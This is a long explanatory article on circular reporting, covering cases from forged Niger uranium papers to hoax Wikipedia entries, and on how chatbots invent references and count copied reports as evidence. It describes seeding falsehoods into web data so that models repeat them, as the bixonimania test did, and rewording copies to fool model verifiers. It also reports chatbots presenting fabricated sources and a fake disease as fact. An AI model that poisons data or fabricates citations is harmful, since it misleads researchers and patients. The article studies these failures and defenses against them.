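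The model simplifies a lot by treating each claim in isolation and assuming that research continues until the question is settled. In practice, a false fact may start to conflict with true ones, and scientists lose interest. But the model shows a problem that tracing sources can't solve. A verifier that checked the origin of the five positive results would correctly find five separate laboratories and no copying, but would still be wrong about the claim.

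### Three reports and one set of forgeries

Intelligence agencies often hide their sources even from each other, which makes circular reporting hard to spot. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from the official US inquiry into failed intelligence on Iraq's weapons, describes how forged papers about uranium from Niger went undetected.

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports on a supposed uranium deal between Niger and Iraq. One included what it called the verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons, signed in July 2000. That report seemed to fit 1999 reporting about a planned visit to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican. The CIA later concluded that the three reports were based on forged documents. All three came from the same forgery, so they did not corroborate one another.

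In February 2002 the agency sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to check the claim. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract and would have known if there had been one, but also recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that he thought had wanted to talk about uranium. According to *Niger Conclusions*, part of the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, most analysts felt that Wilson's findings made the original reports more credible, so an independent check left them more confident in a false claim. The State Department's analysts thought the findings showed that Niger was unlikely to sell.

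In October 2002, an official US estimate included the uranium story. Days later, on 9 October, an Italian journalist gave the documents themselves to the US embassy in Rome. State Department analysts raised serious doubts about them that month, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies until several months later. Meanwhile, they kept answering policymakers' questions with their established view. In January 2003, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence there was for an Iraqi nuclear programme apart from some aluminium tubes. The CIA analysts again cited uranium from Africa and did not mention the doubts.

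President Bush's State of the Union address on 28 January 2003 credited the uranium claim to the British government, which had published its own version the previous September. The WMD Commission does not trace the British claim to the forgeries, so it should not be counted as another copy. The Commission does describe a related problem with the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence articles the president sees each morning. Repeated reports on one topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source.

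### Accident and design

The Niger agreement and the Brazilian aardvark were both deliberate fabrications, but Breves did not intend to get his aardvark joke into newspapers. In 2010, lawyers invented a Brazilian jurist called Carlos Bandeirense Mirandópolis for the Portuguese Wikipedia, only to catch out an intern who copied from the internet. A court in Rio de Janeiro later cited the jurist in a decision. In accidental loops like these, nobody plans the later steps, and the people who repeat the claim mostly believe it.

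In deliberate seeding, somebody intends the claim to be repeated. The marketer Ryan Holiday publicised one version as "trading up the chain". A person places a claim with a small outlet that checks very little, a bigger outlet picks it up, and the person shows that coverage to a still bigger one. After a few rounds the claim has a reputable source, and few readers will know that it started on an obscure blog. Researchers have also seeded falsehoods as tests, including the invented disease bixonimania. An attacker can skip the outlets and plant documents where a verifier will retrieve them.

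Some cases involve both deception and good faith. Whoever forged the Niger papers meant to deceive, but the analysts who repeated the story seem to have believed it. The Senate committee left the forgers' motives to an FBI investigation. Porter and Jick published their letter in good faith, and companies later used it to help sell their products.

How much the first report counts as evidence depends partly on whether the falsehood was deliberate. A half-remembered school trip is poor evidence, but a seeder's report, like the marketing firm's story, is no evidence at all. A seeder can also adapt, for instance by rewording each copy so that they don't look alike, which someone who made an honest mistake has no reason to do.

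### How the cases ended

The aardvark name lasted nearly six years. On 19 May 2014, *The New Yorker* published an article by Eric Randall that traced it to Breves. By the next morning, an editor on Wikipedia's discussion page for the coati had asked other editors not to restore the name without a source from before 2008. This is a good rule because it rules out every copy at once, without anyone having to work out who copied whom.

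An anonymous user objected that the editors were using one newspaper article to prove another wrong. They were, but only Randall's article explained where the name came from. The user also argued that people on the internet now do call coatis Brazilian aardvarks, so the Wikipedia article should include the name and explain its origin. Enough repetition can make a false statement about usage true, but it can't make the footbridge the first welded one in the country.

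Deleting a false statement may not get rid of it. In 2007 somebody added to Wikipedia's rabbit article that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Editors removed this in 2010, but it came back in 2015 with a source dated 2011. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit. Circular citations can also outweigh better evidence. In 2009 Wikipedia's article on a Casio watch acquired the wrong release year, 1991, which the BBC repeated in 2011. People who asked primary sources were repeatedly told 1989, but the BBC's reputation made the error hard to remove, and the correct year returned only after a local television station covered the mix-up in 2019. Inverse's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* describes a fictitious inventor of the toaster, Alan MacMasters, who survived on Wikipedia for more than a decade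 with a photograph and a handful of citations.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* took 37 years to attach a warning to the 1980 letter, and did so on the day it published the Canadian count. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reports that Jick has said he regrets the letter's effect. Support for the belief about β amyloid was still growing in October 2007, when Greenberg's data stop, even though nobody had refuted the critical results in the about twelve years since their publication.

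The Niger story was discredited fastest, about a year and a half after the first report, when the International Atomic Energy Agency examined the documents and immediately recognized them as forgeries. The letterhead was wrong, the signatures were fake, and one paper mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The agency's head reported the forgery to the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. In early April the CIA recalled the three original reports.

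Recalling a report does not recall the documents based on it. When the Senate committee reported in 2004, the intelligence agencies still had not published a correction to their October 2002 estimate. The Commission found a worse case. The agencies had officially discredited another Iraqi source as a fabricator, but the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had circulated his information, failed to make sure that analysts stopped using it. Almost a year later, his information appeared in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations.

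## How do AI systems add to citation loops?

People repeated the claims in the aardvark, painkiller letter and Niger cases from one document to the next, and AI systems can now do part of that work. A chatbot can repeat a planted falsehood to anyone who asks, invent a reference that a researcher then publishes, or cite an encyclopedia page that another AI system wrote.

There are three ways to check a citation for these errors, and each kind of AI error gets past a different one. An existence check tests whether the cited document is real, a support check tests whether it says what it is cited for, and an independence check tests whether its information comes from somewhere other than the claim's other sources.

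### A disease invented for students

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. As she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she wanted to show her students where language models get their information. Developers train the models largely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. To get the name into the archive, she mentioned it in a few blogs and uploaded two fake papers to a preprint server, a site that hosts research before peer review. The papers described the condition as discoloured skin around the eyes caused by blue light from screens.

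Anyone who read the papers should have seen that they were fake. Google Translate renders the name of the lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "the Lying Loser". His university and its city do not exist. The text stated that the whole paper and its fifty patients were made up. HuffPost Greece's *Η ψεύτικη «ασθένεια» που ξεγέλασε AI και επιστήμονες* adds that one paper thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for help with a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and credited funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The disease's name was also a clue for doctors, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

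Chatbots have described bixonimania, a medical condition that never existed, as if it were real. According to To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot called it an interesting and relatively rare condition on 13 April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and recommended seeing an eye doctor, and ChatGPT told users that their symptoms might fit. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that one chatbot said it affected one person in 90,000.

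Straight Arrow News dates the first fake paper to 26 April 2024, thirteen days after Copilot's answer about the disease. If both dates are right, the answer can't have come from the papers and probably came from the blogs. Osmanovic Thunström had expected a few blog mentions to be too little for any model to pick up.

The chatbots' answers also depended on how the question was worded. Some questions named bixonimania, and because she had just invented the word, a search for it could find only her own pages. When she described symptoms instead, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the common causes and mentioned screens and blue light.

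The disease then appeared in the journal *Cureus*, which published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* on 27 November 2024. In this study, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) reported on 250 patients at an Indian hospital who had periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes. They wrote in the discussion that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", citing Izgubljenovic. The claim fits their finding that patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time and those with mild darkening 3.1, but none of the study's results concern bixonimania.

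A verifier that looked up the citation would have found a real document by the named author. The document describes the disease, so the claim would have passed a support check that compares one sentence with another. Reading the whole paper would have exposed the problem, because the paper states that it is invented. The claim would also have failed an independence check, since one person was behind the blogs and both papers, and the *Cureus* article added only a citation to them.

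Osmanovic Thunström told SEE Check that Banchhor and colleagues probably asked an AI system to name rare conditions and checked only that the reference looked legitimate. If that guess is wrong, their citation is an ordinary case of people citing a paper they hadn't read.

Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* reports that *Cureus* retracted the article after its editors discovered that the illness was fictional. Both fake papers are also no longer on the preprint server. In March 2026, Perplexity still called bixonimania an emerging condition, while ChatGPT described it as probably made up or a fringe idea. Google said the earlier answers came from older models, and OpenAI said its current models give more accurate health information.

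The case shows that an absurd paper can reach both chatbots and a peer-reviewed journal with very little effort, but not how often this happens. It also can't show how much the papers contributed, because it was a teaching demonstration with no second fake disease that appeared only in blog posts. An invented word is easier to pass off than a false claim about aspirin, which would compete with thousands of sound ones, because no other page contradicts the invented word. On the other hand, the jokes in the papers probably made the fake easier to spot, and a serious forger would have left them out.

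The last step of the loop has the weakest evidence. Osmanovic Thunström says that the *Cureus* article made the models treat the disease as more real, but she describes no measurements from before and after the article appeared.

News coverage of the experiment has the same structure as the footbridge story, though this story is true. Straight Arrow News credits the journal *Nature* for the chatbots' later answers, and Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* credits the journal for the experiment. HuffPost Greece names the website Oddity Central as its source and takes a quotation from *Nature*.

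### Papers that nobody wrote

A language model that answers from memory can produce a reference as it does any other text, by choosing words that plausibly belong together. The result may combine real researchers, a real journal and a sensible title into a paper that doesn't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented 19.9% to 91.4% of their references, depending on the model and the date. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that letting the model search for documents reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

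Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, found a fabricated citation under his own name in a manuscript submitted in December 2025 (Williamson, 2026, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*). The manuscript cited a 2021 article, "Education governance and datafication", that he never wrote, though he had written on all three subjects in its title and published in the journal named. A web search found the same title dated 2022, in another journal and with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author, but that paper doesn't exist either. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay) describes what is evidently the same fabricated article, which by then had 43 citations in Google Scholar.

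An invented paper can collect citations because of how scholarly search engines work. According to Information Matters, they list not only papers they have found but also papers that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Once somebody publishes an invented reference, a search for its title can then return a result. A cautious author who looks it up finds an entry with several citations, concludes that the paper is real, and cites it too. The false claim in this loop is that the paper exists, and each new citation makes searching for the paper a less reliable way to check that claim.

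Careful researchers can also mistake an invented reference for a real one. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. The rule is sensible because some genuine works appear in search engines only as citations, but Williamson's non-existent article would probably pass. Their count of invented references therefore tends to leave out the ones that people have copied most. They also found that entries with citations but no traceable publication have increased steeply since 2024.

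An invented reference doesn't prove that the author who cites it used AI. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) points out that authors may copy one from Google Scholar or reference-management software. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that one faulty reference appeared in 16 conference papers and had 220 citations in Google Scholar, although *GhostCite* also counts references that give wrong details for real papers as faulty.

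The loop is also older than chatbots. The publisher Elsevier once made up a paper, "The art of writing a scientific article", to show authors how to format a reference. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) reports that the made-up paper had almost 400 citations, apparently because authors left the example in their manuscripts. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) puts the number above 500.

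### How many there are

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. Typing errors and obscure publications always leave some references unmatched in databases, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before chatbots. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

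An audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer invented references than Zhao and colleagues did. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports the audit's results for PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive works out at roughly 14 invented references per hundred papers, compared with about 0.3 in the audit for 2025.

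Differences in method explain at least some of this gap. Topaz and colleagues checked only references that came with an identifying number, so they missed invented references without one. Zhao and colleagues counted every unmatched title above the old level, which would include real references that became harder to match for other reasons. The true figure is probably in between. Both teams found a steep rise, but neither could prove that a model wrote any particular reference.

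Manual counts show the same trend. At three leading language technology conferences, Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers out of 7,236 in 2024 and 275 out of 10,606 in 2025. At a large computing education conference, invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

Most papers with invented references contain only one or two, as did 49 of the 53 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference that *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined. A reviewer would have to spot a single false entry in a list of perhaps forty, and few do. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

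All these figures count bad references rather than false claims. An author may attach an invented paper to a true sentence. This is confidence laundering because the sentence appears better supported than it is, even though readers learn nothing false about the subject.

### Can software catch them?

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a test for software that checks references, using 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real references, for instance by replacing a key word in the title, adding a non-existent author or changing the year. The other 467 came from actual manuscripts. A real paper cited with the wrong authors counts as fake here, so the fakes include more than invented papers.

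The study tested general-purpose models, the commercial detector GPTZero and its own tool, which searches the web and scholarly databases and then compares each detail of a reference with what it finds. The table shows how many fake references each one caught and how many real ones it wrongly rejected.

| System | Altered set: fakes caught | Altered set: real ones rejected | Manuscript set: fakes caught | Manuscript set: real ones rejected |
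|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own tool | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 performed almost perfectly on the altered set, but it rejected almost half of the real references from manuscripts. GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both sets but rejected many more real references in the manuscript set. Both systems struggled mainly to recognise real references in the untidy form people write them in. Shi, Sun and colleagues also noticed that chatbots did not reliably run a search when told to, which may explain some of the erratic results.

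Even 5% is a lot of false alarms when inventions are rare. Take 10,000 references, of which 27 are invented, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. A tool with the accuracy of CiteAudit's would catch about 26 of them and also reject about 514 real ones, so only one alarm in 21 would be right. (The proportion would be better if the tool were also looking for real papers with wrong details, which are probably more common.)

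Badalova and Mayr's test of five other tools had a similar result, though on only 104 references from three documents. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of 33 bad references but rejected 36 of 71 good ones. The tool with the fewest false alarms rejected 20 good references and missed 15 bad ones.

CiteAudit's tool also stores references it has accepted and approves sufficiently similar ones without searching again, so it has the same risk as a verifier that reuses old verdicts.

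Even if these tools were more accurate, they would miss some problems, because they check only that a paper exists and that its details are right. The first bixonimania paper would have passed, since it was online under the title and author that a citation would give. Zhao and colleagues think that citing real papers for claims that aren't in them is more common than citing invented papers, and harder to detect.

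### Encyclopedias written by AI

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a Wikipedia-style encyclopedia written by AI. It grew to more than 885,000 articles, according to The Public's *ChatGPT has started quoting Musk's Grokipedia*. In January 2026 *The Guardian* tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, and found Grokipedia among its sources. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia content had also appeared in answers from Anthropic's Claude.

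ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on more obscure topics, according to Dataconomy, but not on subjects where the press had widely reported Grokipedia's errors, such as the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In one case, ChatGPT repeated claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans that *The Guardian* had already debunked. OpenAI replied that it aims to draw on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints.

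OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also names Google's Gemini. But the entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for any claim not also in the news reports.

Citations of this kind pass an existence check, because the page exists, and usually a support check, because the page makes the claim. But they fail the independence check. If an AI encyclopedia writes an article about the footbridge from the five web pages, and a chatbot then cites that article, the reader has a sixth source. It has the authority of a reference work but still depends on the blogger's school trip.

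News organisations have found passages in Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia, so a claim that appears in both may have only one source. Even where the wording is new, the model that wrote a Grokipedia article and the model that cites it may have been trained on many of the same web pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a claim is true.

This does the most harm on obscure topics. A search on a well-known subject finds many good pages alongside a bad one, but on an obscure subject the bad page may be most of what it finds, much as Osmanovic Thunström's pages were for bixonimania. Propaganda networks that write for chatbots can exploit the same lack of good pages.

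*The Guardian*'s test can't show how often chatbots cite Grokipedia, because the result depends on which questions the journalists chose. It also covers only one step of a citation loop. To complete the loop, someone would have to publish what the chatbot said, and Grokipedia would have to cite that publication.

### Faster, or just more?

Bixonimania reached a peer-reviewed journal seven months after the first fake paper went online, while the aardvark nickname took almost two years to get from Wikipedia into British newspapers. These are only two cases, and they differ in intent. Osmanovic Thunström presented her invented disease as research so that it would spread, whereas Breves changed one line as a joke. Still, the chatbots picked up bixonimania quickly. To Vima dates the start of the experiment to March 2024, so Copilot's answer came at most six weeks later.

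AI seems so far to have added many new errors rather than making each one spread further. Porter and Jick's letter was cited 608 times over 37 years and Elsevier's made-up example more than 500 times, while the paper that Williamson never wrote has 43 citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 147,000 invented references appeared in a single year in only part of the scientific literature. However, the newer inventions have had much less time to collect citations.

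## Do language models count copies as new evidence?

Many language models do count copies as new evidence, depending on the model and on how much the prompt reveals about where the reports came from. If a prompt states exactly how often two reports share an error, the strongest models weigh the reports almost perfectly. If it gives only the reports, some models reject most false claims after one report but accept most of them after three identical copies. Others already accept the false claim after one report, so the copies have little further effect.

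People make the same mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people double count information that reaches them through several channels. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found that people failed to distinguish true consensus from several reports that relied on one original source.

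*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* suggests that this failure has limits. In two experiments, participants rated their confidence in a claim as they saw more posts supporting it on a mock social media site. After a few posts, it hardly mattered whether the posts came from one source or several, but after more posts, participants gave more weight to independent sources.

### A test with exact answers

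Experiments on language models usually can't show how much weight a copied report deserved, because that depends on how the copying happened. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, avoided this problem by inventing the whole situation. A hidden statement is either true or false, and two sources each send three reports about it. Each source forms its own view, and each of its reports then either repeats that view or mistakenly reverses it.

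They could vary the dependence between reports by changing how often the source is right and how often a report flips, while keeping each report right 65% of the time. Dependence here is the correlation between the errors of two reports from the same source, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies. The last column shows the correct confidence after three agreeing reports from one source, starting from even odds.

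| Dependence | Source is right | Report flips the source's view | Three agreeing reports are worth | Right confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 65% |

The effective-number formula would give 1.88 and 1.36 for the middle rows, which is slightly too high. If a source contradicts itself, two reports on one side and one on the other together count as exactly one report, however dependent the reports are, because the chance of a flip cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

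Four commercial models gave a probability for each of 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence. The prompt included the starting probability, the reliability of a report, the dependence, both chances in the table and the source of each report. The models therefore only had to do the arithmetic, without working out whether any source had copied another.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer in all but two cases, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one.

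Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. The weights were 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9, going from independent reports to copies. With copies, a weight of 2.9 turns even odds into 86% confidence, when the right figure is 65%. Some of this is a general overreaction to evidence, since Haiku also gave independent reports about 30% too much weight. But a constant overreaction can't explain why it gave copies almost three times the right weight.

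GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake. More than half of its answers just repeated the starting probability, as if the reports had never arrived. Two open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, overcounted like Haiku: with copies, Qwen2.5-32B gave three reports a weight of 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B a weight of 5.5. (These weights are fitted summaries, and they describe the strong models' answers much better than the weak ones'.)

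The models differed in whether they reasoned as well as in strength, since Opus and Sol reasoned before they answered, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues told the models not to show any working, and the number of Haiku's answers within a tenth of a point of the exact one fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The two runs were done at different times, so a change in the model could explain part of the drop. Still, a verifier that asks a small model for only a number probably gets worse arithmetic than the model could manage.

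### Telling a model to count each source once

Shao and colleagues tried to prevent double counting by telling the model, for each source, to "use only its earliest original report and count it once". This is right for copies, but it discards four of the six reports when they are independent. If all six agree and the claim started at even odds, the correct confidence is 98%, but a model that follows the instruction will give 78%.

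The table shows each model's typical error in percentage points (the square root of its average squared distance from the exact answer).

| Model and prompt | Independent | Dependence 0.3 | Dependence 0.6 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, no instruction | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, count once | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5, no instruction | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
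| Haiku 5.5, count once | 21 | 16 | 11 | 3 |

Opus and Sol got worse because they followed the prompt's instruction in every case. Haiku mostly followed it too, but the instruction began to help Haiku at a dependence somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. With copies, it removed most of Haiku's error.

With the instruction, Luna's typical error on independent reports fell from 28 points to 25, even though Luna gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the starting probability. The instruction may have helped mainly by making Luna repeat the starting probability less often. Whatever the reason, a designer can't judge the instruction by checking how faithfully the model follows it.

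They also tried a softer note, which said that copies and rewordings add nothing, and that the value of different original reports from one source depends on how they came about. This did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it barely helped Haiku with copies, where Haiku most needed to improve. Its typical error there fell only from 18 points to 17.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same side effect on a smaller scale in *Copies or Sources?*, which measures how models count restated evidence. According to Shao and colleagues, adding statements about the sources to the prompt could weaken the models' response to distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or one to three percentage points near even odds. Most earlier tests used exact repeats, which should be counted only once, so they couldn't show what harm the instruction does when reports are only partly dependent,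 as most real ones are.

The instruction makes sense when a model overcounts and the reports are already known to be copies. The verifier's operator can test the instruction by scoring the same model with and without it on claims whose answers they know. Listing the reports under their sources made almost no difference on average, but *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) studies a stronger version in which software groups the records before the model reads them.

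### What the prompt gave away

A verifier with five pages about the footbridge isn't told that their dependence is 0.6. In another follow-up on 998 cases, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact figures and described the dependence in words, on a four-level scale. Opus matched the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the figures. The matches fell because the models lacked the numbers they needed, not because they made arithmetic errors. Opus stayed close, giving three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 at the second level instead of the exact 1.70. But the prompt still described how strongly the reports depended on each other, and working that out is the hard part of a verifier's job.

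The same goes for a control that replaced one report with a word-for-word copy or a paraphrase of another. Opus and Sol treated copies and paraphrases alike, to within 0.0006 in probability. But the prompt identified the original of every report, so neither model had to recognise a paraphrase.

### When the model sees only the reports

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested models without all this help. Their software linked 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. To test the models, they wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed them to invented outlets and asked four models whether each claim was true. The models couldn't have known anything about these people, and they accepted at most 1% of the claims when they weren't shown a report.

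The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
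| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three different wordings, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated copies of a report as confirmation. Llama responded only to the extra outlet names, and three copies from a single outlet had no effect on it. phi4 responded to both the extra copies and the extra names. Stating in the prompt that the identical reports were one source had no significant effect on either model.

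Both of these models accepted claims less often when shown ten copies than when shown three, and nobody knows why. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% of the claims when shown three copies and seven unrelated reports.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, much like the agents in the first section that accepted claims from a single publisher. Removing copies can't help such a model much, because the one remaining report is usually enough for it to accept the claim.

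Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most discerning model, but an attacker could exploit its behavior by rewording each copy. Two extra copies from new outlets did not significantly affect its verdicts, whereas it accepted every claim presented in three different wordings. When identical text appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, its acceptance rate fell to 50%. Stating that the copies were independent did not make any of the four models more likely to accept a claim.

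When a note disclosed that the three reports shared an origin, Pro rejected every claim. This was an overcorrection, because three copies of a report should count as much as the report itself, and Pro accepted 64% of claims backed by one report. The note also made Pro reject true claims about invented people. The choice of answers was part of the problem. When Pro could also answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims with one report.

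The true-or-false format doesn't explain the whole effect of copying. When phi4 could also answer "Unsure", it accepted 33% of the false claims after one report and 96% after three copies.

Most of these questions have no exact right answer, because the prompt usually doesn't say who copied whom or whether anyone checked the story first. A modest rise like Pro's could be reasonable. Llama's jump from 6% to 71% on identical text is much harder to defend, especially since different wordings changed its figure less.

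### A repeated post against a government record

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models two sources that disagreed, whereas in the earlier tests every report agreed. Each prompt contained tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as a nationality, and the model had to pick one of the two versions. The study measured a source's influence by how far adding the sources' names to the tables changed the probability of an answer.

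With one table on each side, the models generally preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. The experimenters then gave the social media side a second voice in three ways:

- Two users each posted the same table. Every model now preferred the social media version, and the average shift was 33.9 points.
- The same two users appeared together in the heading of a single table. The models kept their preference for the government, and the average shift was 6.2 points.
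- One user's table appeared twice. Every model preferred the repeated version, and the average shift was 30.0 points.

A second user adds the same amount of support whether the table appears once or twice. Adding that user had little effect on the models, while repeating the table had a strong effect, so their apparent preference for the majority was mostly a response to repetition. The models also tended to favor a repeated table with no named source over a sourced table that appeared once.

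Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues had more success training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in conflicts between government and social media, source types absent from the training. They tried this on only one small model, so nobody knows how well it carries over to larger ones.

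Their method probably shows the effect of repetition at its strongest. They read off the probability of the letter for each answer without letting the model reason, and both versions of each fact were equally plausible, so little besides the second copy could influence the answer. However, most of the models still chose one version in most cases when they could say that the question had no answer.

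### Knowing the origin and using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) separated repetition from independence more finely. In its scenarios, observers record something, such as an object's location, and messengers relay the records faithfully. The prompt includes which record each message came from, so a model can trace every message to its root source.

The study made three changes and measured how far each moved the models' choices. It first repeated a report, then had a second speaker relay it, and finally gave that speaker a separate record. A negative number means that the models chose the claim less often.

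| Model | Repeat the report | Add a speaker with the same record | Give that speaker a separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +3 | +1 | +75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | +42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17 | +10 | +27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | +7 | +35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2 | +6 | +59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7 | +8 | +20 |

The separate record had the largest effect in all eleven models for which they report this comparison, as it should. This is a much better result than the one from the repeated tables, but the copies still affected some models. Repetition alone moved Claude Opus 4.7 17 points towards the claim. It moved GPT-6 Sol 23 points away from it, perhaps because repetition looked suspicious.

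A model can also identify a shared origin but not take it into account. When asked directly, Qwen3.8-27B answered every question about the origin of the messages correctly. But in another part of the benchmark, its choices changed by only 0.4 points depending on whether two reports shared an origin, while GPT-5.4's changed by 70 points. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar gap for medical claims whose evidence comes from a single clinical trial.

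The same model can also treat shared origins differently in different settings. GPT-6 Sol moved by 42 points in the simple comparison above but by only 0.7 in the other part of the benchmark, where the sources' track records also varied. Some sources had been right seven times out of eight and others four times out of eight. GPT-6 Sol almost always followed the better record, which left little room for anything else to affect the result. If a verifier shows its model a credibility score next to each page, the model might likewise follow the scores and largely ignore shared origins, even if nobody intended that.

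Zhang and colleagues also tested whether instructions could change these habits in three Qwen models. They restated the facts about each source in an organised list, then added a general rule for weighing evidence. In Qwen3.5-9B, the rule raised the effect of separate origins from 36 points to 58. The scenarios don't fix how likely each version is to be true, so there was no exact answer to compare this with. The larger effect could be an improvement, or an overcorrection like the one the count-once instruction produced in Opus and Sol.

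### Why the results disagree

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that most of their models heavily discounted exact repetitions, which seems to contradict the experiment with the repeated tables. But each of their twelve models worked on a problem before receiving a proposed answer from a user or a software tool, so it had its own work to weigh against the repeated answer. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the answer is 127. A model that can do the sum already leans towards some answers, whereas it has no basis for an opinion about the nationality of an invented person.

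They describe the process with a short formula:

new support for an answer ∝ (old support)^w × effect of the message

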